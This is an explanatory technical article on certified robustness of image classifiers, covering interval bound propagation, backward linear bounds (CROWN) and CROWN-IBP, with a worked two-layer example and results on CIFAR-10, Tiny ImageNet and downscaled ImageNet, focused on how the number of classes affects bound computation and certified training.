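# Certified robustness on image datasets with many classes: Tiny ImageNet, ImageNet and the limits of bound propagation

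## What is certified, and how bounds pass through a network

Certified robustness is the study of classifiers whose predictions come with a proof that no change to the input image within a stated size can alter the predicted class. The subject grew out of work on adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but a neural network misclassifies them. The first defences were supported only by testing, which, unlike a proof, could not rule out new attacks within the stated size, and many of them were soon broken. Wong and Kolter (2017) noted in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* that attackers had broken many of the defences submitted to one leading conference before its reviewers had finished reading.

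One common way to produce such proofs is to pass a set of possible inputs through the network layer by layer, computing bounds on every neuron's value. Researchers developed this technique largely on datasets with ten classes, such as handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). On ImageNet, the standard benchmark of image recognition, which has 1,000 classes, the same methods needed much more computation and certified few images. The number of classes matters because of what the proof has to cover and how the bounds work, even though the permitted change to an image is the same size however many classes there are.

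### The condition to prove

A classifier for K classes is a function f that takes an image x and returns K scores, called logits, where fᵢ(x) is the logit of class i. It predicts the class with the largest logit. We write t for the true class of an image x₀.

An adversary may change every pixel value of x₀, each by at most ε, the perturbation radius. The permitted images form a box around the original:

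B = { x : |xⱼ − x₀ⱼ| ≤ ε for every pixel value j }

The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change it makes to any single coordinate, and robustness to perturbations bounded in this norm is called ℓ∞ robustness. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1, so a radius of 1/255 lets each value move by up to one step on the 8-bit brightness scale. Each change is small, but a 64×64 colour image has 12,288 such values, and the adversary may change all of them at once, each in the most damaging direction.

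For each wrong class i, the margin is the true class's logit minus that class's logit:

mᵢ(x) = fₜ(x) − fᵢ(x)

There are K − 1 margins, and the classifier gives the right answer at x when all of them are positive. The image x₀ is certified when a program has proved that they stay positive throughout the box:

min over x in B of ( min over i ≠ t of mᵢ(x) ) > 0

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, state the problem as this double minimum. The two minima can be taken in either order, so a program can find the smallest margin over the box for each wrong class separately, then check that all of them are positive. Wong and Kolter set up their method this way, with one optimisation problem per wrong class.

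Finding the exact minimum of the margin is NP-hard for networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) mentions an exact solver that can take several hours for one input to a network with 300 neurons. Practical methods therefore compute a lower bound, a number guaranteed to be no greater than the true minimum. A positive bound completes the proof, but a negative one is inconclusive, because the image may be vulnerable or the bound may be loose. Programs that work this way are called incomplete verifiers. Complete verifiers keep dividing the problem until they reach an answer, and they need far more computation.

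Standard accuracy is the percentage of unperturbed test images that a classifier labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the percentage for which it provably gives the correct label at every point in the box. Many papers instead report verified error, which is 100% minus certified accuracy.

Papers often report a third percentage alongside these two, the accuracy under attack. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the image in the direction that raises the classifier's loss and pulls it back into the box if it leaves. The true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, Wong and Kolter trained a network with 1.80% error on clean images and 4.11% under PGD, and proved that no attack within this ε could raise the error above 5.82%, so the true worst-case error was between 4.11% and 5.82%. For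 a conventionally trained network of the same design, with 1.07% clean error, PGD raised the error to 81.68% and the bound was an uninformative 100%.

A network can withstand a strong attack and still be vulnerable to a perturbation that the attack missed. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. A small network still classified a handwritten eight correctly after 200 steps of PGD from each of 10 random starting points, but exhaustive search then found a perturbation of the same size that made the network classify it as a two.

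### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) requires the least computation of any method for getting a lower bound. It gives each neuron a lower bound l and an upper bound u, and computes each layer's bounds from those of the previous layer. At the input, l = x₀ − ε and u = x₀ + ε.

An affine layer computes z = Wh + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b a vector of biases. Fully connected and convolutional layers both have this form. Take the centre c and the half-width r of the incoming intervals:

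c = (u + l)/2, r = (u − l)/2

The centre goes through the layer like any ordinary input, and the half-width goes through the absolute values of the weights:

c′ = Wc + b, r′ = |W|r

The new bounds are l′ = c′ − r′ and u′ = c′ + r′. The absolute values are needed because, in the worst case, every term in the sum takes its worst value, whatever the sign of its weight. A ReLU never decreases, so the program simply applies it to both ends of the interval, which gives new bounds of max(0, l) and max(0, u).

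Computing all the intervals takes about as much work as two ordinary passes through the network. The resulting bounds are loose. Each interval is correct for its own neuron, but two neurons in the same layer depend on the same pixels, and the intervals don't record that dependence. The next layer's bounds therefore have to cover combinations of values that no single image can produce.

Gowal and colleagues removed one source of this looseness at the very end of the network. One could bound all K logits and then subtract the largest possible wrong logit from the smallest possible true one. It is better to fold the subtraction into the last layer. If row wᵢ of the last weight matrix produces logit i, then

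mᵢ = (wₜ − wᵢ)h + (bₜ − bᵢ)

and the program bounds the margin directly from the intervals on h, the last hidden layer. Anything that raises both logits equally now cancels before the bounding starts.

### Backward linear bounds

Linear bound propagation tracks how each margin depends on the pixels by building a linear function of the input that lies below the margin everywhere in the box. Methods of this kind are also called LiRPA (linear relaxation based perturbation analysis). One of the best-known is CROWN, by Zhang, Weng and colleagues, which works backward from the output to the image.

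Affine layers are already linear, so only the ReLU units need approximating. Suppose that the input z to a ReLU lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0, the output is simply z. If u ≤ 0, the output is 0. In the remaining case, l < 0 < u, the unit is unstable, and two straight lines enclose it:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1

The upper line is the chord that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph on the interval. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope α between 0 and 1 is valid. CROWN takes α = 1 when u is larger than |l| and α = 0 otherwise, which keeps the gap between the lines small. Wong and Kolter gave the lower line the same slope as the upper one. Both methods need l and u for every hidden neuron in advance. These bounds can come from IBP or from a separate backward computation for each hidden layer, which takes much more compute.

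With the lines in place, the program carries a coefficient matrix A from the output to the input, together with a vector d of constants. The steps are these:

1. Start with one row per wrong class. Row i holds wₜ − wᵢ, and dᵢ holds bₜ − bᵢ, so that the margins equal Ah + d exactly.
2. At a ReLU layer, look at the sign of each entry of A. A positive entry calls for the lower line of that neuron, a negative entry for the upper line, because a lower bound on a sum must make the positive terms small and the subtracted terms large. Multiply the entry by the slope of the chosen line, and add the entry times the line's intercept to d.
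3. At an affine layer z = Wh + b, replace A by AW and add Ab to d.
4. Repeat until the columns of A stand for pixel values.

The result is a set of K − 1 guarantees, m(x) ≥ Ax + d, valid for every x in the box. One step remains, to turn linear functions into numbers. A linear function takes its smallest value over a box at a corner, where each pixel has moved by ε against the sign of its coefficient. For a row a of the matrix, with constant d, that gives

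lower bound = a·x₀ + d − ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + …)

No search is necessary.

In step 2, the choice between the two lines depends on the sign of the entry, which can differ from row to row. The same neuron may contribute its upper line to the margin over "cat" and its lower line to the margin over "truck". Each wrong class therefore needs its own row all the way back to the pixels, so the number of rows grows with the number of classes.

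### A two-layer example

Both methods fit on paper for a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and three classes. The hidden layer computes

z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂

and a ReLU turns these into h₁ and h₂. The logits are

f₁ = 2h₁ + 1, f₂ = h₁ + h₂, f₃ = h₁ − h₂

Let the input be x₀ = (2, 1), with true class 1 and ε = 1, a radius chosen for easy arithmetic. At x₀ itself h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 1, the logits are 7, 4 and 2, and the prediction is right. The two margins are

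m₂ = f₁ − f₂ = h₁ − h₂ + 1, m₃ = f₁ − f₃ = h₁ + h₂ + 1

with values 3 and 5. In the box, x₁ runs from 1 to 3 and x₂ from 0 to 2.

| Step | Interval bounds | Backward linear bounds |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden neuron | z₁ between 1 and 5, so h₁ between 1 and 5 | h₁ = z₁, since z₁ is never negative |
| Second hidden neuron | z₂ between −1 and 3, so h₂ between 0 and 3 | z₂ ≤ h₂ ≤ 0.75z₂ + 0.75 |
| Margin m₂ | 1 − 3 + 1 = −1 | z₁ − 0.75z₂ + 0.25 = 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ + 0.25, at least 0.5 |
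| Margin m₃ | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 | z₁ + z₂ + 1 = 2x₁ + 1, at least 3 |
| Outcome | no proof | certified |

In matrix terms, A starts with the rows (1, −1) and (1, 1). The ReLU layer changes them to (1, −0.75) and (1, 1), because h₂ has a minus sign in m₂ and a plus sign in m₃. The first affine layer then gives (0.25, 1.75) and (2, 0). For m₂, the last step is 0.25·2 + 1.75·1 + 0.25 − 1·(0.25 + 1.75) = 0.5.

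The true minimum of m₂ over the box is 1, so the image is robust, but IBP fails to certify this. h₁ equals 1 only at the input (1, 0) and h₂ equals 3 only at (3, 0), yet the intervals allow both values at once. Bounding the three logits separately and then subtracting would give an even looser lower bound of −5 for m₂, because f₁ is at least 3 and f₂ is at most 8.

The gap tends to widen with depth, since each layer starts from the loose bounds of the one before. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, work through a network with two hidden layers of two neurons each. IBP places its single output between −56 and 32, and backward linear bounds place it between −42 and about 24.3. The network is small enough to go through the cases by hand, which gives a true range of −33 to about 18.9.

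Linear bounds are not always tighter than interval bounds, since tightness depends on the network and its training as much as on the method. In the example, IBP gives a lower bound of 0 on h₂, while the lower line with slope 1 gives −1, because a straight line through the origin goes below zero where the ReLU does not. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, also found IBP tighter in full-scale networks trained with interval bounds. For one such network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, IBP certified 26.66% of the test images and CROWN only 17.32%. On MNIST at ε = 0.4, the figures were 83.24% and 0.43%. Xu and colleagues note that a lower line of slope 0 makes the relaxation provably tighter than the interval one, though in the example that choice would weaken the bound on m₃ from 3 to 2.

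### Training against an upper or a lower bound

A network with standard training is nearly impossible to certify, as the 100% error bound on MNIST shows. The remedy is to include robustness in the training loss.

The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true class. In terms of margins it is

L = log(1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ)), with the sum over all wrong classes i

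The loss L falls as any margin grows. Robust training aims to minimize the largest value of L over the box, averaged over the training images. That value is as hard to compute as the exact minimum margin, so training has to use one of two kinds of substitute.

Adversarial training runs an attack such as PGD on each training image and minimises the loss at the perturbed image it finds. That image is only one point in the box, so its loss is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and reducing it does not guarantee that the worst-case loss falls. Networks trained this way withstand attacks well, but the training provides no proof that they are robust.

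Certified training uses IBP or linear bounds to compute lower bounds on all the margins, then substitutes them into the formula for L. Smaller margins give a larger loss, so the result is an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Wong and Kolter proved this for cross-entropy and a wider class of losses. Reducing the upper bound during training therefore limits the worst-case loss.

In the two-layer example, the loss on the clean input is 0.055, and the worst loss in the box, at the point (1, 0), is 0.349. An attack that stopped at (2, 0) would give 0.318, backward linear bounds give 0.505, and IBP gives 1.349. The attack is by far the closest here, but it is the only unsafe estimate of the three, because it underestimates the worst loss.

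An upper bound this loose distorts training. To lower it, the optimiser must find weights for which the bounds are tight, and such weights tend to fit the data less well. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, Wong and Kolter's certified training at ε = 0.1 raised the error on clean images from 9.36% to 21.73%. Yet evidence from several years suggests that the tightest bound that is practical to compute is not the best one for training. Kaulen and colleagues report that the leading methods in 2026 still get their upper bounds from IBP.

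### The datasets

The four datasets contain labelled colour photographs and range from 10 to 1,000 classes. The last column of the table gives the score of a classifier that returns the same label for every image. No perturbation can change its output, so its certified accuracy on a balanced test set with K classes is 1/K. A method has to score higher than this for its certificates to be useful.

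| Dataset | Classes | Resolution | Training images per class | Usual ℓ∞ radius | Constant classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32×32 | 5,000 | 2/255 and 8/255 | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 32×32 | 500 | none settled | 1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 64×64 | 500 | 1/255 | 0.5% |
| Downscaled ImageNet | 1,000 | 64×64 | about 1,280 | 1/255 | 0.1% |

Most certified training methods were first tested on natural photographs using CIFAR-10. The radius 2/255 is the easier setting and 8/255 the harder, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues also reported results at 16/255. CIFAR-100 has the same image size and also has 50,000 training images, but they are divided among ten times as many classes, so it would be the cleanest test of the effect of adding classes alone. The main early papers on bound propagation skipped it, though, and moved from CIFAR-10 to versions of ImageNet.

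Tiny ImageNet contains reduced-size images from 200 of the ImageNet classes. Downscaled ImageNet also shrinks the images, but keeps all 1,000 classes and nearly 1.3 million training images. It comes in several resolutions. Gowal and colleagues, and later Xu and colleagues, used the 64×64 version with a radius of 1/255. That radius is an eighth of the one in the harder CIFAR-10 setting, so any lower certified accuracy on ImageNet occurs even though each pixel can change much less.

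### Where the number of classes enters

A larger K can hurt in four separate ways.

- Computation per class: backward linear bounds need a row of coefficients for each wrong class, so the time and memory for the backward pass grow roughly in proportion to K.
- More margins in the minimum: one margin without a proof is enough to lose the image, and with 1,000 classes there are 999 places for the proof to fail.
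- A harder task: the network has more labels to confuse and, on these datasets, fewer training images for each than CIFAR-10 provides. An image that the network misclassifies can never count as certified, so standard accuracy is a ceiling on certified accuracy.
- More terms in the loss bound: the sum inside the logarithm has K − 1 terms, and each carries the slack of its own margin bound. If every margin had a lower bound of exactly zero, the bound on the loss would be log K, which is 2.3 for 10 classes, 5.3 for 200 and 6.9 for 1,000.

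Computation is the easiest of these to isolate, because one can measure running time and memory directly. The other three all reduce certified accuracy, and moving from CIFAR-10 to Tiny ImageNet changes them together, along with the resolution and the radius. A drop in certified accuracy between the two datasets is therefore weak evidence for any single cause.

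## Interval bounds on ImageNet with 1,000 classes (2018)

To certify an ImageNet classifier, researchers needed a bound they could feasibly compute at every training step. In 2018 the main alternative to intervals was the linear method of Wong and Kolter, which Wong and others had extended to larger networks. Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind could not scale it beyond a network of 47,000 hidden units, even with ten classes. With interval bound propagation (IBP), they trained a network of 1.8 million hidden units on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. As far as they knew, it was the first ImageNet model with a provable bound better than that of a constant classifier.

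### The experiment

The network was a WideResNet-10-10, a residual network with few layers and very many channels in each. It had 8 million parameters. The group's largest network trained on ten-class datasets had more parameters (17 million) but fewer hidden units (230,000). Hidden units are the better measure of size for bound propagation, because each needs its own interval.

The network took 56×56 crops of images from the 64×64 version of ImageNet, taken at random positions in training and from the centre in testing. The adversary could change each of the crop's 9,408 pixel values by up to 1/255. Training ran for 200,000 steps of 1,024 images each, or 160 epochs (passes through the training set), on 32 Google TPU cores.

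The group trained the same architecture in three ways. The table converts their error rates to accuracies.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.16% | 0.00% | none |
| Adversarial | 48.48% | 29.97% | none |
| IBP | 15.96% | 9.12% | 6.13% |

In the original table, the IBP model has a standard error of 84.04% and a verified error of 93.87%. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues report the same figures in *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*, the conference version of the paper, as do Xu and colleagues, who worked on the same dataset two years later. The test set had 10,000 images, so the model was verified on 613 of them, compared with about 10 for a constant classifier.

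Later methods improved on these results, beginning with Xu and colleagues, who lowered the verified error to 91.27% in 2020. The results were modest even in 2018, when the best ordinary ImageNet classifiers had an error of 16.1%, and the DeepMind group acknowledged this. There is also some reason for caution about single figures from the group's work, because Xu and colleagues note that other researchers could not easily reproduce its IBP result for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The DeepMind paper gave a verified error of 68.44%, and a later run by others gave 70.81%.

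### Two passes, whatever the number of classes

Storing each interval as a centre and a half-width lets IBP use only two matrix multiplications per affine layer. Working with the lower and upper ends directly would take four, because computing each end requires separate multiplications by the positive and negative weights. A ReLU is easier to apply to the ends, so the program converts between the two forms, which takes little computation compared with the multiplications.

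Interval propagation computes one interval for each hidden neuron, independent of the classes, and uses it for all K − 1 margins. Backward linear bounds can't share work across margins in this way.

On a small MNIST network, Gowal and colleagues measured 1.5 seconds per epoch for ordinary training and 3.5 seconds for IBP. Adversarial training with seven PGD steps, the usual defence without a proof of robustness, took 8.5 seconds. The linear method of Wong and colleagues took two minutes, even with random projections to save time.

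Xu and colleagues later timed IBP training on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet with four types of network. It took roughly 1.9 to 2.5 times as long as ordinary training on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, and 2.0 to 3.1 times as long on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200. The ratio barely changed for three of the network types, but rose from about 2.3 to 3.1 for the WideResNet.

### Merging the last layer with the margins

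The number of classes does enter at the last layer, where the program turns intervals into margins. Let c and r be the centre and half-width of the intervals on the last hidden layer. If the program bounds every logit and then subtracts, the lower bound on the margin over class i is

(wₜ − wᵢ)c + bₜ − bᵢ − (|wₜ| + |wᵢ|)r

If it subtracts the weights first, as Gowal and colleagues did, the bound becomes

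(wₜ − wᵢ)c + bₜ − bᵢ − |wₜ − wᵢ|r

The two bounds differ only in the last term. When a neuron's weights for the two classes have opposite signs, merging doesn't improve the bound. When they have the same sign, the bound improves by twice the smaller weight (in absolute value) times the neuron's half-width. In the two-layer example of the previous section, h₁ has half-width 2, weight 2 for the true class and weight 1 for class 2. The improvement is 2·1·2 = 4, which is the difference between the separate bound of −5 and the merged bound of −1.

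The first term of the merged bound comes from the ordinary logits at the centre c. The last term needs a new row |wₜ − wᵢ| for each wrong class, and this is the remaining computation that depends on K. With 512 neurons in the last hidden layer, as in the group's larger CIFAR-10 networks, 999 wrong classes require about 511,000 multiplications per image, compared with about 4,600 for nine. Any classifier with 1,000 outputs does a similar amount of work in its final layer, so the extra arithmetic is manageable.

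Computing these bounds can use more memory than an ordinary final layer, which applies one matrix to the whole batch, because the rows |wₜ − wᵢ| change with the true class. A program that stored them separately for each of 1,024 images would hold about 520 million numbers, or 2 gigabytes in single precision. However, these rows are needed only at the final layer, whereas backward linear bounds carry K − 1 rows through every layer.

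Merging helped a small network more than a large one when Gowal and colleagues tested it on MNIST at ε = 0.4, with ten training runs per setting. With cross-entropy, the loss they adopted, merging lowered the median verified error from 25.67% to 24.94% for the small network and from 16.39% to 16.33% for the large one. With a softplus loss, which penalises each margin separately, it lowered the small network's error from 30.09% to 26.21%. Their explanation is that networks with more capacity can adapt until the bounds are tight even without merging. They did not run this comparison with 1,000 classes, so the value of merging on ImageNet is unknown.

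### Why untrained bounds are useless

Interval bounds take little compute, but on a network with random weights they are far too wide to learn from because of how those weights are chosen. A neuron with n inputs adds up n terms, and with random signs most of the sum cancels, so its typical size grows like √n. Standard initialisation schemes therefore draw weights of size around 1/√n, which keeps activations stable from layer to layer. But the half-widths of the intervals are multiplied by |W|, whose entries are all non-negative, so nothing cancels and the sum grows like n. With weights of size around 1/√n, the half-widths grow by a factor proportional to √n at every layer.

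Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, worked out the factor. Write Δᵢ for the gap between the upper and lower bound of a neuron in layer i, before the ReLU. In a plain feedforward network at initialisation, the expected gap is

E(Δᵢ) = (n/2) · E|W| · E(Δᵢ₋₁)

The ReLU removes half of the gap on average, hence the division by 2. Under Xavier initialisation, a common default, the factor is √n/4. A convolution with 3×3 filters and 64 input channels has n = 576, so it multiplies the gap by 6. Ten consecutive layers of this kind multiply it by about 60 million. One fully connected layer in the experiments of Shi and colleagues had 32,768 inputs and a factor of 45.25.

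A growing gap is not yet proof of a loose bound, since the true range of the neuron might be growing too. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, compared the two directly. They studied networks without ReLUs, in which the exact range is easy to compute. With L layers, the true half-widths of the outputs and those from IBP are

true: |W_L ⋯ W₁|ε, IBP: |W_L| ⋯ |W₁|ε

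where ε stands for a vector with the radius in every entry. The true range lets terms of opposite sign cancel before the absolute value, and IBP does not. Take the hidden layer z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂ with the output z₁ − z₂. The output equals 2x₂, so its true half-width is 2ε, but IBP gives 4ε.

Mao and colleagues define tightness as the ratio of the true half-width to the IBP half-width, which is 1/2 in this example. They proved that at initialisation, tightness falls polynomially with network width and exponentially with depth. For two layers of normally distributed weights, it is about 1.25/√d, where d is the number of hidden neurons. With 500 hidden neurons, tightness is 0.056, so the IBP intervals are about 18 times too wide.

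Gowal and colleagues found that the first-layer filters of their IBP-trained networks were very sparse, and concluded that IBP training strongly limits a network's capacity. Larger networks were therefore preferable, especially for a task with 1,000 classes. But the larger the network, the more its intervals explode at the start of training.

### Raising ε and the weight of the certified loss

If training started at the full radius with such bounds, every margin would have an enormous negative lower bound, and the quickest way to lower the loss would be to shrink the network's weights until its output no longer depended on the input. All margins would then be zero and the loss would be log K. Something similar happened on MNIST, where none of the networks that Gowal and colleagues trained at ε = 0.4 without gradually increasing ε exceeded 11.35% accuracy. Ones make up 11.35% of the MNIST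 test images, so the best of these networks probably classified every image as a one.

Their remedy was to begin with ordinary training and bring in the bounds slowly. The loss has two parts:

L = κ · (loss on the clean image) + (1 − κ) · (loss computed from the margin bounds)

Both parts are cross-entropy losses. The weight κ falls from 1 while ε rises from 0. When ε = 0, the intervals have no width, so the two parts are equal and the expression is the ordinary loss.

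On ImageNet, the first 10,000 steps were ordinary training. Over the next 100,000 steps, ε rose linearly to the training radius and κ fell linearly to its final value. The group tried final values of 0 and 1/2 and kept the better one. They report that 1/2 worked well on ImageNet. At step 60,000, the radius was half its final size, and with a final κ of 1/2, the certified part of the loss had a weight of 1/4. The last 90,000 steps used the full radius, and the group cut the learning rate at steps 120,000 and 180,000.

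The κ schedule protects standard accuracy, since a network that still has to fit clean images is less likely to end up with bounds that are tight but useless. The ε schedule makes training possible because interval widths shrink with ε, in proportion to it when there are no ReLUs. With a target of 1/255, the first step of the ramp has a radius of about 4 × 10⁻⁸. Ten layers that together widen the interval by a factor of 60 million would turn this into a half-width of only about 2.4 at the output. A loss of that size still gives a useful gradient, so the optimiser can reduce the network's amplification of intervals before ε grows much further.

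On ImageNet, the long ramp took half of all training steps. Shi and colleagues describe the ramp as a slow way to find a better starting point for training at the full radius, and they and others later shortened it.

By the end of training, the intervals can be surprisingly tight. Gowal and colleagues checked this on smaller networks with a complete verifier, switching to a faster relaxation if it hadn't finished an image within ten minutes. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the verified error was 8.21% with IBP alone and 8.05% with the complete verifier. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, it was 68.44% and 67.96%. The gap was wider at the smaller radius of 2/255, with 55.88% and 49.98%. A complete verifier was too slow for the ImageNet network, so its 6.13% comes from intervals alone, and the true share of robust images may well be higher.

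### Where the accuracy went

PGD left the IBP-trained network with 9.12% accuracy, so even a perfect verifier could have added at most 3 percentage points to its verified accuracy. The larger loss was in standard accuracy, which fell 35 points, from 51.16% with ordinary training to 15.96% with IBP training. Adversarial training of the same architecture lowered standard accuracy by less than 3 points and gave 29.97% accuracy under attack. That network may have been robust on many images, but nobody could prove it for any of them.

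The comparison suggests that the requirement that intervals be able to prove the result limited the IBP network's accuracy, rather than the difficulty of recognizing 1,000 classes at this radius. Mao and colleagues show how severe this requirement is in the extreme case where the bounds are exact. For a two-layer network without ReLUs, IBP is exact for every input box only if all paths from any given input to any given output contribute with the same sign. If no weight is zero, the outputs for 1,000 classes must then fall into at most two groups. Outputs in the same group respond to each input with the same sign, and outputs in different groups respond with opposite signs. Real networks have ReLUs and need only come near this condition, so the theorem explains why accuracy falls but not by how much. In Mao and colleagues' experiments with ReLU networks, IBP training made the bounds almost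 exact.

The large number of classes did not by itself prevent training on propagated bounds, because the fastest bound ran on 1,000 classes with roughly the computation of two forward passes. Whether it also lowered the certified share is harder to tell. On ImageNet, 38% of the IBP network's correct predictions were proved robust, compared with 63% using intervals alone for the same group's CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255, twice the radius. A lower share would be expected with 999 margins to prove instead of nine, but the two networks also differed in architecture, image size and training data per class.

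## CROWN-IBP and the cost of each class

Interval bounds needed little enough computation to run on 1,000 classes, but they were so loose early in training that Gowal and colleagues spent half of their ImageNet run raising ε to its full value. Linear bounds are much tighter on an untrained network. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues combined the two in CROWN-IBP, a training method that uses intervals for the hidden layers and one backward linear pass for the margins. It did better than IBP on CIFAR-10, but the computation needed for its backward pass grows in proportion to the number of classes.

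### Two opposite problems

IBP training sometimes fails. Zhang and colleagues used it to train eight medium-sized networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with the weight κ of the clean loss falling from 1 to 1/2 as in the ImageNet experiment. The median certified accuracy was 24.41%, but the worst network reached only 2.07%, below the 10% a constant classifier would score. With CROWN-IBP, all eight architectures reached between 23.34% and 26.52%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to the loose bounds at the start of training.

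Training on linear bounds alone has a different problem, which is that it encourages small weights. The last step of the linear bound subtracts ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients, and the simplest way to reduce that sum is to shrink the weights. Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018) found in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* that many filters in their networks became exactly zero, which left much of the capacity unused. Zhang and colleagues tracked the size of the weights in one layer of a small MNIST network while ε rose from 0 to 0.3. The weights kept growing under CROWN-IBP, but under the linear method of Wong and colleagues they did not grow, and at about ε = 0.2 they began to shrink while the verified error climbed.

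### Intervals forward, linear bounds backward

For each training image, CROWN-IBP works as follows:

1. Intervals pass forward through the network and give a lower and an upper bound for every hidden neuron, and also an interval bound on each margin.
2. The bounds on the hidden neurons determine the two straight lines that enclose each unstable ReLU.
3. A matrix with one row per wrong class passes backward from the margins to the pixels, as in CROWN, and gives a second lower bound on each margin.
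4. The program mixes the two bounds with a weight β between 0 and 1:

m = (1 − β) · m_IBP + β · m_CROWN-IBP

The mixture is still a valid lower bound, because neither number exceeds the true minimum and so their weighted average can't either. The linear column of the earlier two-layer example was a CROWN-IBP computation, since the bounds on its hidden neurons came from intervals. In that example, IBP gave −1 for the margin m₂ and the backward pass gave 0.5, so β = 1/2 would give −0.25.

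In most experiments, β starts at 1 and falls to 0 while ε rises. Training therefore starts with the tighter linear bounds and ends with interval bounds alone, so the program can skip the backward pass after the ramp. Zhang and colleagues found that the average difference between the two bounds was large at the start of the ramp and close to zero by the end, because the network had learned weights that suit interval bounds.

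Zhang and colleagues conjecture that giving up the linear bounds helps because intervals are easier to optimise. Interval propagation is equivalent to a ReLU network of the same depth that takes the two corners x₀ − ε and x₀ + ε as its inputs, so training on interval bounds resembles ordinary training. Linear bounds involve a more complicated computation, and training on them tends to shrink the weights instead. The MNIST measurement is consistent with this conjecture, but the question remained open. At the smallest CIFAR-10 radius, 2/255, linear methods had done better than IBP, and there the group kept β at 1 throughout.

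### The gain on CIFAR-10

Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods on the largest architecture that Gowal and colleagues had used for CIFAR-10, with three schedules for κ. For each method and radius, the table gives the results for the schedule with the highest certified accuracy. Error rates have been converted to accuracies.

| Radius | Training | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy |
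|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | IBP | 60.78% | 49.60% | 44.81% |
| 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 71.52% | 59.72% | 53.97% |
| 8/255 | IBP | 41.57% | 31.27% | 29.19% |
| 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 45.98% | 34.58% | 33.06% |
| 16/255 | IBP | 31.03% | 23.34% | 21.88% |
| 16/255 | CROWN-IBP | 33.94% | 24.77% | 23.20% |

Certified accuracy rose by 9.2, 3.9 and 1.3 percentage points, and standard accuracy rose at every radius too.

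The gain at 2/255 overstates the difference between the networks, because the group verified the CROWN-IBP network with linear bounds and the IBP network with intervals. CROWN-IBP's verified error of 46.03% is only about 4 points lower than the 49.98% that a complete verifier gave for the IBP network of Gowal and colleagues. Still, the CROWN-IBP network's accuracy under PGD was also 10 points higher, so it was probably more robust as well as easier to verify. At the two larger radii, the group verified both networks with intervals, so the whole gain comes from training.

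Gowal and colleagues had reported a verified error of 68.44% at 8/255. Zhang and colleagues also learned that others could not easily reproduce this result because it required an additional adversarial training loss. Without that loss, the verified error was 73.52%.

### One row for each class

The cost of the backward pass follows from the size of the matrices. From here on, r stands for the cost of one ordinary pass through the network and no longer for a half-width. Take a fully connected network with L layers of n neurons each. In an ordinary pass, every layer multiplies a vector of length n by an n×n matrix, which takes n² multiplications, so

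r = Ln²

The backward pass multiplies a matrix with K rows by the same weights, which takes Kn² multiplications per layer and K · Ln² in total. Its cost is therefore O(K·r). (Only K − 1 rows are needed, but implementations often keep a row of zeros for the true class.)

CROWN in its original form also uses backward passes to bound the hidden neurons, treating each hidden layer in turn as if it were the output. The n neurons of layer m need n rows, and these rows travel back through m layers, at a cost of mn³. Summed over all layers, this comes to about

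L²n³/2 = (Ln/2) · Ln²

The network has N = Ln neurons to bound, which takes about N/2 ordinary passes because the average neuron sits halfway up the network. CROWN computes an upper and a lower bound for each hidden neuron, which doubles the work, and the cost is O(N·r).

CROWN-IBP thus replaces a factor of N with a factor of K. A method can also propagate linear bounds forward, expressing each neuron as a linear function of the pixel values. Xu and colleagues point out that the computation then grows with the number of perturbed inputs, because each neuron needs a coefficient for every pixel value. Forward propagation removes the dependence on K, but an image usually has far more pixel values than there are classes.

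Ignoring constant factors, the four approaches would need roughly this much computation for each image on the 2018 ImageNet network, with its 1.8 million hidden units and 9,408 inputs:

| Bounds | Cost grows with | Ordinary passes per image |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | neither classes nor neurons | 2 |
| CROWN-IBP | number of classes | 1,000 |
| Forward linear bounds | number of inputs | 9,400 |
| CROWN at every layer | number of neurons | 1.8 million |

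Zhang and colleagues described CROWN-IBP as well suited to networks with far fewer outputs than hidden neurons. Even 1,000 classes is few in that sense, and CROWN-IBP would reduce the computation CROWN needs by a factor of 1,800. But training repeats the computation for every image at every step. The ramp on ImageNet lasted 80 epochs, and computing 999 rows at every step would require about as much arithmetic as 80,000 epochs of ordinary forward passes.

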